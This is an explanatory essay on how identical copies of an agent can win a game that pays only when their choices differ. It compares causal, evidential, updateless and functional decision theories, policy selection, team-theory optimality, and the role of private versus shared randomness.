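# Games that identical agents win only by choosing differently

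## The game, and what it means to play against a copy

In the choose-differently game, two players each pick one of two options, A or B, without talking to each other. Both win a prize if their picks differ; otherwise, neither wins anything. Game theorists also call it an anti-coordination or anti-matching game, or the XOR game, after the logical operation that yields "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Two friends can usually rely on some habit or convention that sets them apart. The game becomes a problem for the theory of rational choice when the players are copies of one agent, because whatever reasoning leads one of them to A tends to lead the other to A as well.

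Some theorists have argued since the 1960s that two players who know they reason alike can cooperate where ordinary self-interested players would betray each other. In the choose-differently game, this likeness is a handicap because the players win only if their choices differ. How well the copies do depends on what distinguishes them, such as a number on a card, a coin that each flips in private, or a difference in what they remember.

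### The rules, and Omega's part in them

The table gives the prizes, Player 1's first and Player 2's second. The sum of $10 is arbitrary.

| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks A** | $0, $0 | $10, $10 |
| **Player 1 picks B** | $10, $10 | $0, $0 |

The players' interests coincide in every cell, so it makes no difference whether they are selfish or care about each other. The table also stays the same if A and B trade places, so the prizes alone give neither player a reason to prefer A to B. The names "Player 1" and "Player 2" are for the reader's convenience. The set-up may or may not give the players themselves numbers, and one version of the game depends on whether it does.

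By convention, the character who runs these games is called Omega. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Omega is a superintelligence from another galaxy that predicts which boxes of money people will take, then sets the boxes in front of them. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of this discussion, describes Omega as sometimes a perfect predictor and sometimes an almost perfect one. Omega has a simpler role in the basic choose-differently game, where it copies the agent, puts the copies in separate rooms, tells each of them the rules, collects the two picks and pays.

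Omega's honesty matters more here than its foresight. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My Fundamental Question About Omega* argued that the point of Omega is to remove uncertainty, since the rules are exactly as Omega states them. A copy therefore doesn't need to wonder whether the other copy exists or whether the prize is real, and only has to decide what to choose.

### Three things that copies may share

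"Copy" can mean several things, and the differences decide what the players can do. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, described an agent as a program S that receives an input X, a string of bits holding all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y, which is the decision. If the program also uses random numbers, one can write them as a separate argument R. The two picks are then

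Player 1's pick = S(X₁, R₁)

Player 2's pick = S(X₂, R₂)

The same S appears in both lines, which means the players are copies running the same decision procedure. Their programs can be written differently. Dai pointed out that choosing an output for S also settles the output of any logically equivalent program, meaning one that always returns what S returns for the same input.

Copies may receive the same input or different inputs. If one wakes in a blue room and the other in a red room, their inputs X₁ and X₂ differ, and the procedure could respond to the colour. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) describes a way to predict a person's choice by making a replica of the person and putting it in a replica of the person's predicament, which keeps both the procedure and the input the same.

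A computer program often gets its random numbers from a generator, a formula that turns a starting number (the seed) into a long, irregular-looking sequence. Copying the program together with its seed also copies the sequence, so two such copies that each "flip a coin" will get the same result. A private coin is a source of randomness that gives each copy a result independent of the other's.

If both players run the same procedure S on the same input X with the same random numbers R, they make the same pick. A cleverer S doesn't change this, because both players run it. They can win only if X or R differs between them, and even then they may not, because S might ignore the difference or respond to it unhelpfully.

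### Two calculators and one sum

The choices of two copies are correlated, although neither choice causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, illustrated this with two calculators that both compute 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number, even if the calculators are on opposite sides of the world. The displays match because both calculators compute the same sum, not because either one affects the other.

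Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the two calculators' sums subjunctive dependence. A more common name is logical correlation, which means dependence between two outputs that holds because both come from the same or similar reasoning, with no causal link between them. It differs from causal dependence, as when a scribe in Paris writes down whatever the Paris calculator displays. It also differs from a statistical match that arises by coincidence. If the Paris and Tokyo calculators both happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still be pink had the scribe bought a green one. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) wrote of "quasi-causing" what one's double does, and said explicitly that this is not true causation.

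Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a human calculator and an alien one, built without any contact, would agree just as well as two whose makers learned arithmetic from the same tradition. The agreement therefore does not require an ordinary common cause. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) makes a related point by modeling the situation as a network of causes. In such a network, the two outputs are independent once an observer knows the physical state of each calculator. Yet an observer who knows the full physical state of both machines but has not done the sum can be unsure what either will display and still be certain that they will agree. Timeless decision theory, an earlier proposal of Yudkowsky's, fixes this by adding a node for the abstract arithmetical fact and making it the parent of both outputs. The theory treats the output of the agent's own decision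 procedure as another fact of this sort.

Logical correlation seems to come in degrees. *Logical Correlation*, a LessWrong post that tries out some formulas, compares an agent with a twin whose only difference is a slightly longer fingernail, which makes it a different algorithm only in a pedantic sense. It then considers a program that gives the same outputs as the agent for quite different reasons, so a small change in the input would make their outputs differ. Intuitively, that program is much less similar to the agent than the twin is, but there is no established way to measure by how much. This problem does not arise with exact copies.

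### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, and Albert Tucker named it (Hofstadter, 1983, *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*). In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent plays against her psychological twin, who reasons the same way in a separate room. Each must cooperate or defect. The table lists the agent's payoff first.

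| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

In either column the agent gets $1,000 more by defecting, so she defects if she compares the cells column by column. Her twin makes the same comparison and also defects, so each gets $1,000.

The argument for cooperating first rules out two of the four cells. The twin reasons the same way as the agent, so both make the same choice, and only the matching outcomes, top left and bottom right, are possible. A million dollars each is better than a thousand each, so the agent cooperates. Leslie found considerations of this kind overwhelming. He also noted that Lewis, whose own paper hints at them, did not accept them, and the disagreement continues.

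By the same reasoning, two copies playing the choose-differently game with the same input and the same random numbers must both pick A or both pick B, and either way they get nothing. They are linked just as strongly as in the prisoner's dilemma, where the players' interests partly conflict and their likeness rules out the outcomes in which one exploits the other. But the payoffs are different here. The players have no conflict of interest, and both want the outcomes in which they choose differently, which are the ones their likeness rules out.

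Hofstadter (1985) describes a similar problem in *Metamagical Themas*. You cannot bear to miss Concert A, but you are curious about Concert B, which is on the same evening. Your friend Jane, whose taste in music is identical to yours, could go to B and report back, but her taste sends her to A as well. The more alike your tastes are, the more useful her report would be, and the less likely you are to get it. The payoffs differ slightly from those of the choose-differently game, since both friends would rather be at A, but both cases involve the difficulty of getting someone who thinks like you to choose differently.

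### Strategies, policies and equilibrium

A pure strategy is a single action. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, such as "A with probability 0.3, otherwise B", and the agent chooses at random using those probabilities. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every input the agent might receive. A policy can give different responses to different inputs, but if only one input is possible, it is the same as a pure or mixed strategy.

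Hofstadter checked whether mixing helps in the prisoner's dilemma. His payoffs were $3 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual defection, and $5 and $0 when one player defects on a cooperator. If both players cooperate with the same probability p, each can expect

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

This increases up to p = 1, so certain cooperation is best and randomizing doesn't help. The middle term covers the case where the agent defects and the other player cooperates, and it assumes that the two random devices are independent. Copies that shared their random numbers would never choose differently. They would both cooperate with probability p and both defect otherwise, for an expected payoff of 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. In the prisoner's dilemma, both formulas are highest at p = 1. Whether the copies share random numbers matters much more in a game that pays only for mismatches.

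A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, since from any other cell at least one player does better by switching to "defect". In the choose-differently game, the two mismatched cells are equilibria. "Both pick A" and "both pick B" are not, because a player who switched alone would win $10. The equilibria are the right outcomes, but the concept doesn't determine which player should take A. It also relies on one player changing while the other stays put, which two copies who match in everything cannot do.

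### Four rules for choosing

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The agent's choice does not cause the twin's, so a CDT agent holds the twin's choice fixed and defects.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news to learn she had performed. She calculates the expected utility of each act on the assumption that she performs it, taking into account what the act indicates about the other copy. Her cooperating would be strong evidence that the other copy cooperates too, so she cooperates.

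Under updateless decision theory (UDT), proposed by Dai, an agent follows the policy that looks best from before any input arrived. McAllister formalised two versions in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory* (2011). On receiving input X, a UDT1 agent computes the expected utility of each possible output for that input and returns the best one. A UDT1.1 agent computes the expected utility of every complete mapping from inputs to outputs, finds the best mapping f\*, and then returns f\*(X). Both versions count the logical consequences of a choice as well as its physical ones, and cooperation with a twin depends on this. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out, an agent who chose whole policies but recognised only physical causation would have no reason to cooperate, since her policy does not physically affect her twin's.

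Superrationality is Hofstadter's rule that players in a symmetric game should assume all equally rational players will reach the same strategy, and pick the strategy that is best for all to share. He compared the players to two schoolchildren in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 and both get 39 without communicating. When he put a prisoner's dilemma to twenty friends by letter, fourteen defected and six cooperated. One of the defectors, Sidney Nagel, reasoned much as a causal decision theorist would, that his choice could not affect anybody else's. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) call it controversial, "to say the least", that knowing the other players are similarly able is enough to support the superrational argument. Exact copies do not need that assumption, because they run the same procedure and so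 share a strategy, whether or not the procedure is rational.

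## Two copies that have been given different numbers

In Wei Dai's version of the choose-differently game, Omega tells you that it has just copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Your number is 1. The rules and the $10 prize are the same as before. Both copies run the same procedure S, but one receives the input "1" and the other receives "2", so S can return A for one and B for the other.

Most people find this easy. Dai was interested in it because his own theory, UDT1, seemed to get it wrong. A UDT1 agent looks only for the best output for the input it has received. Dai had assumed that this would automatically produce a good overall strategy, because UDT1 accounts for the logical correlation between copies, but the numbered copies seemed to be a counterexample. McAllister gives the title of Dai's post about them as *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*.

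### Why UDT1 loses

A UDT1 agent needs a way to estimate what would follow from each output it might give. In McAllister's formal statement, it does this with a function M, called a "mathematical intuition". M takes an input, a possible output and a possible course of events, and returns the probability that events would go that way if the algorithm gave that output on that input. Dai did not explain in detail how M works.

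For the copy numbered 1, the important unknown is what S returns on "2". Dai considered two things that M might imply about it.

Suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B. The agent then expects the copies to match whatever it does, so it values both A and B at $0. The copies do match, and they get nothing.

Now suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Both outputs are worth $10, so the agent has no reason to prefer one and might as well choose A. But the copy numbered 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing again and the assumption is false.

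Intermediate estimates don't help either. Let q be the agent's probability that the other copy picks differently. If q is the same whether the agent picks A or B, each option is worth $10 × q, so the two are tied for every value of q. The agent then chooses by whatever habit it has for breaking ties, and if that habit is "take the first option", both copies take A.

A UDT1 agent could win if M predicted different choices for the two copies. If copy 1 were already confident that copy 2 would pick B, it would pick A, and if copy 2 were already confident that copy 1 would pick A, it would pick B. Both beliefs would be true. However, no step in UDT1 ensures that the copies have these beliefs. Each copy could instead expect the other to pick B, and then both would pick A and lose.

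### Choosing a policy before looking at the number

Dai's repair, UDT1.1, has the agent compare every possible policy without considering its own number. A policy assigns an output to each input, so with two inputs and two outputs there are four policies.

| Policy | Copy 1 picks | Copy 2 picks | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on 1, A on 2 | A | A | $0 |
| B on 1, B on 2 | B | B | $0 |
| A on 1, B on 2 | A | B | $10 |
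| B on 1, A on 2 | B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. The agent chooses one of them, say "A on 1, B on 2", before looking at its number. Its number is 1, so it picks A. The other copy does the same calculation, chooses the same policy, sees that its number is 2 and picks B. Each gets $10. The calculation does not depend on the input, so, as McAllister points out, an agent that remembers the winning policy never has to calculate expected utilities again.

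The logical correlation between the copies is as strong as before, but it now applies to their choice of policy, on which they need to agree. The table shows what each copy gets if each adopts and follows one of the two winning policies.

| | Copy 2 adopts "A on 1, B on 2" | Copy 2 adopts "B on 1, A on 2" |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy 1 adopts "A on 1, B on 2"** | $10 | $0 |
| **Copy 1 adopts "B on 1, A on 2"** | $0 | $10 |

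The copies win if they adopt the same policy and lose otherwise. The numbers turn the problem of choosing different actions into one of choosing the same policy, which copies are very good at. Their actions then differ because each copy applies the policy to its own number.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call this way of deciding "policy selection". They argue that it can never do worse than choosing an action after seeing one's input, because an agent can always select the policy of responding to each input as it would have anyway. An agent that responds to each input separately can't always reproduce the best policy. They trace the idea to David Gauthier's 1994 work and treat it as one of two ideas behind updateless decision theory. The other is to count the logical consequences of a choice as well as its physical ones. The numbered game requires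 both, because an agent that selected a policy while regarding the other copy's policy as already fixed would be choosing a row in the table above without knowing the column.

### Breaking the tie

The copies must also break the tie between the two winning policies in the same way. Any fixed rule works, such as choosing the first winning policy on the list, provided that both copies list the policies in the same order. Exact copies will, because making the list is part of the calculation they share.

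Random tie-breaking can spoil this. Suppose each copy uses a private coin that selects "A on 1, B on 2" with probability p and the other winning policy otherwise. They win if they select the same policy, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 1 when p is 0 or 1 and is lowest, at one half, when p is one half. Two copies that toss fair private coins to choose between perfect policies therefore win half the time, for an expected $5 each. They would do equally well by ignoring their numbers and tossing the coins to choose between A and B. If the copies share their random numbers, tossing doesn't lower their chance of winning, because they get the same result and adopt the same policy.

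In a LessWrong discussion, someone asked whether updateless decision theory allows randomization. Someone replied that an agent wouldn't want to randomize here, because Omega has given it a unique identifier that a well-chosen deterministic strategy can use. A theorem about teams whose members share one objective supports this. Meshram (2021), in *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games*, shows that randomness unrelated to the state of the world cannot improve such a team's best result, whether the members receive it privately or in common. The expected result is linear in each member's probabilities when the other members' probabilities are fixed, so some deterministic set of rules does at least as well as any random one. Meshram cites earlier work showing that symmetric teams may need to randomize, which becomes relevant once the copies lose their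 numbers.

A participant in a later LessWrong discussion argued that UDT1 would have a problem even without the tie, calling tie-breaking a technical assumption that every decision theory makes. He proposed a variant in which both copies prefer one of the mismatched outcomes to the other. Suppose they get $12 each if copy 1 picks A and copy 2 picks B, and $10 each for the reverse. A UDT1.1 agent then finds a single best policy.

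A UDT1 agent's result depends on what it assumes about the other copy. If it assumes that the copies will differ, copy 1 values A at $12 and B at $10, so it picks A. Copy 2 picks B by the same method, and they win, which makes the assumption true. If the agent assumes that the copies will match, it values both options at nothing and the copies lose as before. If it requires a proof before assuming anything, it can't proceed, because it can't prove what copy 2 will do from copy 1's choice of A. Removing the tie helps an agent that already has the right belief about the other copy, but UDT1 still can't supply that belief.

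### Is the obvious answer enough?

Several readers of Dai's post thought he had made an easy problem look hard. One described how he would solve it. He spontaneously paired A with 1 and B with 2, as in the familiar numbering of the alphabet, so his copy probably would too. He would therefore pick A and expect his copy to pick B.

This works if the copies know the alphabet. Another reader objected that it relies on two orderings that people already associate with each other, and asked what would happen if the options had unfamiliar names and Omega presented them to each copy in a different order. A third reader suggested sorting the names alphabetically and giving the first option to the first player. Copies would sort the names the same way, but players with different habits might not, and some labels have no agreed order.

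Dai replied that the readers had missed his point. He was asking whether an agent could find the right choice by considering logical correlation alone. He had not meant the problem to be confusing in the way Newcomb's problem is, and had given a method for solving it himself. He also complained that people tended to describe how they would make a decision, when the task was to design an algorithm that would handle this and every other problem it might face.

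His reply seems right, and the readers' solution is evidence for it. The man who matched letters to numbers first thought of a complete policy, judged that his copy would think of the same one, and then applied it to his own number. This is the UDT1.1 procedure, with familiarity as the tie-breaker. This reasoning shows that people find policy selection natural, not that it is unnecessary for an agent.

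One reader raised a different objection, that the argument from symmetry should be rejected because receiving "1" and receiving "2" are not really symmetrical. Dai uses symmetry in two places. He first uses the fact that the rules treat A and B alike to get from "S(1) = A implies S(2) = A" to "S(1) = B implies S(2) = B". The objection applies to the later step, where copy 2 "goes through the same reasoning" and also settles on A. A UDT1 agent could break ties according to its number, for example by taking A if the number is odd and B if it is even, and two such agents would win.

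But they would win by luck, as another reader's challenge shows. He asked what would change if Omega told the numbered copies to give the same answer, and he thought the difference shouldn't matter. Once the copies have numbers, copy 1's A and copy 2's A are separate acts that happen to share a name. Swapping the names of copy 2's options turns each game into the other.

He is right about UDT1.1 agents. In each game, two of the four policies win, and the agent finds them in the same way. But UDT1 agents who break ties in favour of A also win the game of matching. If they expect to match, both options are worth $10, and if they expect to differ, both are worth nothing. Either way the options tie, so both agents take A and win. Agents with the odd-and-even habit choose differently, so they lose this game and win the other. The tie-breaking habit decides the outcome of both games for UDT1 agents,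 who never check whether it suits the rules.

The reader who posed this challenge thought the answer was mutual prediction, with each player considering how the other sees it. Dai asked how this would solve the numbered game and said he didn't see how it could work at all.

### The game of obeying instructions

The participant who had proposed the variant without a tie gave a second example in the later discussion. Alice and Bob are in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. An experimenter privately tells each which button to press, and the two instructions may be the same or different. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100. If neither obeys, they win nothing.

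| | Bob obeys | Bob disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice obeys** | $500 | $100 |
| **Alice disobeys** | $100 | $0 |

The game has only one equilibrium, in which both obey, so there is no tie between good policies. Its author nevertheless claimed that UDT1 can't solve it. He meant a strict version of UDT1, in which the agent looks for provable facts of the form "if all my instances that receive this input take this action, I will get this much". Suppose the experimenter tells Alice to press button 1. She would like to prove that the prize is $500 if everyone with that instruction obeys it. She can't, because Bob may have received the other instruction, and the statement doesn't cover what he does with it.

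A UDT1.1 agent looks for proofs about whole policies, which are easy to find. If both players follow the policy "press the button I am told to press", each gets $500 whatever the instructions are. If both disobey every instruction, they get nothing. If both always press button 1, the result depends on the instructions. When the experimenter chooses the instructions by two fair coin tosses, both players obey by accident a quarter of the time and exactly one obeys half the time, for an average of $175.

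Another participant was puzzled by the claim. Surely it is better to obey, he said, unless obeying makes it less likely that the other copy obeys. The arithmetic is on his side if the agent can use probabilities. Let q be the probability that Bob obeys given that Alice does, and r the probability that Bob obeys given that she does not. Then

Value of obeying = $500q + $100(1 − q) = $100 + $400q

Value of disobeying = $100r

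Obeying is worth at least $100 and disobeying at most $100. The two are equal only if q is 0 and r is 1, which would mean Bob always does the opposite of Alice. In every other case, a UDT1 agent that works with probabilities obeys.

The example is therefore weaker than the numbered copies as a case against UDT1. It defeats agents that act only on a proof of their exact payoff, while the numbered copies also defeat agents that use probabilities, unless their estimates or tie-breaking habits happen to suit the game. The game's author accepted that the result is less clear if agents can use a vaguer mathematical intuition, and said that the only way to find out would be to formalise that intuition.

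He paired the game with another that UDT1 can solve, even though it has more than one equilibrium. Alice and Bob again have two buttons each, but no instructions. If both press button 1, each wins $100, and if both press button 2, each wins $200. If they press different buttons, they win nothing. Both players have the same input, so they both press 1 if the agent outputs "1" and both press 2 if it outputs "2". The agent therefore picks 2. On his account, UDT1.1 is needed when the players receive different inputs and have to coordinate their responses.

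### Optimal for each person and optimal for the team

Team theorists had a name for this difficulty long before anyone discussed updateless agents. Team theory, the branch of mathematics to which Meshram's theorem belongs, studies decision makers who share one objective but may each observe something different. Each member follows a policy, called a decision rule. A set of rules is team-optimal if no other set gives a better expected result, and person-by-person optimal if no member can improve the result by changing only their own rule.

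Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025), in *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?*, note that when all members have the same objective, person-by-person optimality is the same as Nash equilibrium. Every team-optimal solution is an equilibrium, but some equilibria are not team-optimal. One example is "both press 1" in the game with two buttons and no instructions, where neither player can do better by switching alone, but both would do better by switching together.

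The numbered copies have a less obvious example. Let a be the probability that copy 1 picks A and b the probability that copy 2 does, using private coins. They win with probability

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b − 2ab

If both probabilities are one half, the copies win half the time. Neither can improve on this alone, because every choice wins half the time against a fair coin. So a pair of fair coins is person-by-person optimal, even though the team can win every time. If copy 1 raises its probability by t and copy 2 lowers its own by t, the chance of winning rises to ½ + 2t², which reaches 1 when t is one half. To improve, the copies must change their probabilities in opposite directions at once, and they can arrange that only by choosing a policy for both numbers together.

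This gap doesn't arise in some problems. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) summarises results that go back to Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, two founders of the field. If the members' actions don't affect what other members observe, and the cost they want to minimise is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), then under mild further conditions a person-by-person optimum is also a team optimum. This is because a point on a bowl that no single member's adjustment improves is generally the bottom. The numbered game's cost is not convex but saddle-shaped, with the pair of fair coins at the middle. The cost stays level if only one copy changes its strategy, but if both change, it rises along one diagonal and falls along the other.

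Diffractor (2024) draws the same connection in *UDT1.01*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum. A UDT1 agent considers changing only its own move, like a player who acts independently of the others, and such players can end up in an equilibrium that is not the best one. The comparison doesn't quite fit UDT1 as Dai described it, since M can model the other copies' outputs as varying with the agent's own. But UDT1 doesn't specify how M should model these outputs when the copies have different inputs, and an agent that treats them as independent is then doing person-by-person optimization.

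Team-optimal solutions are equilibria, and the participant who proposed the instruction game pointed out a practical use for this fact. If everyone wants the same outcome, a player can reasonably follow their part of the best joint policy unilaterally, because nobody has an incentive to depart from it. The player doesn't need to prove theorems about the other players' minds, as they might before cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. Another participant objected that this justifies assuming the others will play their part, but doesn't remove the need for the assumption. If the others have already settled on a different policy, playing one's part of the best one may be a mistake. Dai himself had doubted that his repair would extend to agents with different preferences.

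### Timeless and functional decision theory

When Dai described the fault in UDT1, he thought that Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory probably shared it, but he didn't understand that theory well enough to be sure. The question is easier to answer for the theory's successor, functional decision theory (FDT), because Yudkowsky and Soares wrote an equation for it.

According to the equation, an agent with input x represents its decision procedure's output on x as a variable in its model of the world, sets that variable to each possible value in turn, and works out what follows. The copy numbered 1 therefore sets the variable for the procedure's output on 1, but not the one for its output on 2. If it believes that copy 2 picks A with probability one half, A and B are each worth $5, which is the same tie that made UDT1 fail.

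The LessWrong post *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* shows that the same feature can undo cooperation between twins. Someone clones a deterministic agent, randomly makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate, and tells each its role. The copies then play a prisoner's dilemma in which the guard always gets one point more than the inmate would in the same position. The inmate's payoff is listed first.

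| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

A guard who follows the equation treats the inmate's action as fixed, because the equation varies only what the procedure returns for guards. Defecting then gains the guard 2 points if the inmate cooperates and 4 if the inmate defects. The inmate reasons likewise, so both defect and get −1 and 0, whereas the policy "cooperate in either role" would have given them 3 and 4. An agent that knew it was about to enter this game would not want to follow the equation. Yudkowsky and Soares criticise CDT for the same reason, that by its own standard agents should abandon it.

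According to the post, it doesn't help if both outputs depend on some deeper computation that the copies share, because an agent following the equation sets the output variable directly, which cuts the variable's links to whatever would otherwise determine it.

However, Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated the problem in a footnote. They prefer a version of FDT in which agents choose among policies, and they say that this makes a difference "in certain multi-agent dilemmas" but not in the ones their paper discusses. After a reader pointed this out, the post's author agreed that the preferred version seems to escape the objection, and added a correction. The published equation still shares UDT1's fault, and the post's author was disappointed that such an important distinction had been left out of the paper's main formula.

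The footnote's "multi-agent" may be too narrow. In another online discussion, a critic described a single agent who will learn whether some quantity O is 0 or 1 and then choose action 0 or 1. A predictor who doesn't know O estimates the probability that the agent takes action 1 in each case. If u is the estimate for O = 0 and v the estimate for O = 1, the agent's payoff is

u − 100(u − v)²

If an agent never randomizes, an accurate predictor's estimates are all 0 or 1. Always taking action 1 then gives a payoff of 1, and always taking action 0 gives 0. But an agent that always takes action 0 expects −99 from changing only its response to O = 0, and −100 from changing only its response to O = 1, so it won't switch unless it considers changing both responses together. A defender of the paper conceded that "multi-agent" was the wrong description, but maintained that policy selection matters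 only when winning requires something like several instances of the agent coordinating before they see their inputs.

### The cost of considering every policy

A UDT1.1 agent with two possible inputs and two possible outputs has only four policies to compare. The number of policies is the number of outputs raised to the power of the number of inputs, so ten inputs and two outputs give 1,024. The number grows much faster if the agent acts repeatedly and its policy must cover every history of observations it might have. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each step, five steps give 31 histories at which the agent must act and about 2.1 billion policies. Six steps give more than nine quintillion policies.

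Diffractor began the *UDT1.01* series with this problem, aiming to adapt updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power. An agent that might face any environment cannot safely skip any policy in its search, because for each policy one can construct an environment that rewards following exactly that policy and punishes every departure from it. Diffractor ruled out most such environments and looked for a method closer to UDT1 that improves a policy until small changes no longer help. This approach sets aside the coordination between different inputs that Dai introduced UDT1.1 to achieve.

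This kind of gradual improvement can fail for the numbered copies. Suppose an agent starts with some probability of picking A for each number and repeatedly adjusts both probabilities a little in whichever direction improves the chance of winning. If the probabilities differ at the start, even slightly, the difference grows until one number always gets A and the other always gets B. If they start equal, every adjustment is the same for both, so they stay equal and settle at one half, which gives the copies an even chance of winning.

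## Two copies that nothing tells apart

Now suppose Omega leaves out the numbers. The copies have the same memories, wake in identical rooms and hear the same rules. The winning policies in the numbered game gave one answer to "1" and another to "2". Here there is only one input, so a policy can give only one answer.

### Why a fixed rule always loses

A procedure is deterministic if its input alone determines its output. Suppose both copies run the same deterministic procedure S on the same input X. Both then pick S(X), so their picks match and they win nothing.

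The proof assumes nothing about how S works. S may simulate the other copy, search for theorems about it, or reason "my copy will pick A, so I should pick B". In the last case, the other copy reasons the same way and also picks B. More time to think doesn't help, because both copies have the same thoughts at every step.

Planning ahead fails for a similar reason. Before the copying, the agent can decide that one copy will take A and the other B, but when the copies wake, neither can tell which choice it was assigned. A UDT1.1 agent that considers only deterministic policies has two options, "pick A" and "pick B", both worth $0. Because there is only one possible input, UDT1 and UDT1.1 make the same comparison, so switching to UDT1.1 doesn't help here as it did with the numbered copies.

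### Tossing a private coin

The copies can do better if each has a private coin. Suppose S picks A with probability p. Because the coins are independent, Player 1 picks A and Player 2 picks B with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse happens with the same probability. The copies therefore win with probability

2p(1 − p) = ½ − 2(p − ½)²

The squared term is zero when p is one half and positive otherwise, so a fair coin is best. It gives the copies a 50% chance of winning, for an expected payoff of $5 each. A coin that chooses A with probability 0.7 gives them a 42% chance, and one that chooses A with probability 0.9 gives them an 18% chance.

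A more elaborate use of private randomness cannot raise the chance of winning above one half. However many coins a copy tosses, and whatever formula it applies to the results, it picks A with some overall probability p. The other copy runs the same process independently, so the chance of winning is again 2p(1 − p). To do better, the copies would need some way to compare their results, such as exchanging messages.

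Meshram's theorem, which showed that randomizing doesn't help the numbered copies, does not apply here because it assumes that each member of a team can follow a different rule. These two copies must both use the same probability p, so their expected payoff is quadratic in p and can be highest when p is between 0 and 1.

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies a version with two identical self-driving taxis. One group of people needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The taxis score 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. If they must share a strategy, they do best by each tossing a fair coin, for an average score of 1.5. This is also a Nash equilibrium, because if one taxi tosses a coin, the other can't change the average.

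The taxi game is an instance of a general theorem. In a symmetric game where all players receive the same payoff, any shared strategy that no small shared change can improve is a Nash equilibrium. Emmons and colleagues also show that such a strategy can be fragile when it involves randomizing. The taxis would do better if one favored home and the other favored work, just as the numbered copies did better by making opposite changes to their fair coins. Indistinguishable copies can't do this because they can only raise or lower their probabilities together, and moving together away from one half lowers their expected payoff.

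### When the coins are not private

If the copies share their random numbers R, both picks are S(X, R), so the chance of winning is zero whatever p is.

A program that Omega copies along with its seed is in this position. Human copies who toss real coins are in it too if the world is deterministic and their rooms match atom for atom, because both coins then land the same way. A coin is private only if physical chance enters the toss or the copies' surroundings differ in a way that affects it. The copies need not be able to perceive the difference beforehand.

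An agent may not know whether its coin is private. If the coins are shared with probability s and independent otherwise, the copies win with probability

(1 − s) × 2p(1 − p)

This is still highest when p is one half, for any s below 1. Tossing a coin that turns out to be shared does not hurt the copies' chances, because they would also have lost without it.

### How the theories value the coin

The table gives the value of each option when the coins are private. The CDT agent believes that her copy will pick A with probability q.

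| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Pick A | $10 × (1 − q) | $0 |
| Pick B | $10 × q | $0 |
| Toss a fair coin and obey it | $5 | $5 |

For an EDT agent, picking A directly is evidence that she will lose, because her copy almost certainly picks A too. If she tosses a coin, her copy does as well, and they have an even chance of choosing differently. She therefore strictly prefers the coin.

She also has a reason to obey the coin once it has landed. Suppose it lands on the side for A. Half the time her copy gets the same result, and then the two will match whether they obey or not. The other half of the time, her copy gets the result for B. If she expects a copy with that result to obey, picking A is worth $5 and picking B is worth nothing. But her reason depends on that expectation. The two results are different inputs, like the numbers 1 and 2, so an agent who decides separately after each result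 can run into the trouble that UDT1 had with the numbered copies. An agent who chooses the whole plan, "toss and obey", in advance avoids this trouble.

A superrational player chooses the shared strategy that maximizes 2p(1 − p), so she tosses a fair coin. A UDT agent who can choose randomized policies does the same.

A CDT agent never strictly prefers the coin. Whatever the coin's bias, its expected value is a weighted average of the values she expects from A and B, so it can't exceed the better of the two. If she thinks her copy is equally likely to pick A or B, so that q is one half, she is indifferent because every option is worth $5. If she breaks the tie by taking the first option, her copy does the same and they both pick A.

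If instead she expects her copy to pick A, she prefers B. But she knows that her copy reasons as she does, so her own inclination towards B is a sign that the copy is inclined the same way, and she should lower q. A then looks better, but the same reasoning leads her back to B. Her expectation is stable only at q = ½, where she is again indifferent. CDT permits her to toss the coin but doesn't require it.

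Her error grows when the copies share random numbers. Suppose she believes that her copy will follow a coin that always lands the same way as hers. She calculates that she can win $10 for certain by doing the opposite of what her own coin indicates. Her copy makes the same calculation, so both go against their coins and their choices match again. An EDT agent who knows the coins are shared expects to win nothing, whichever option she picks.

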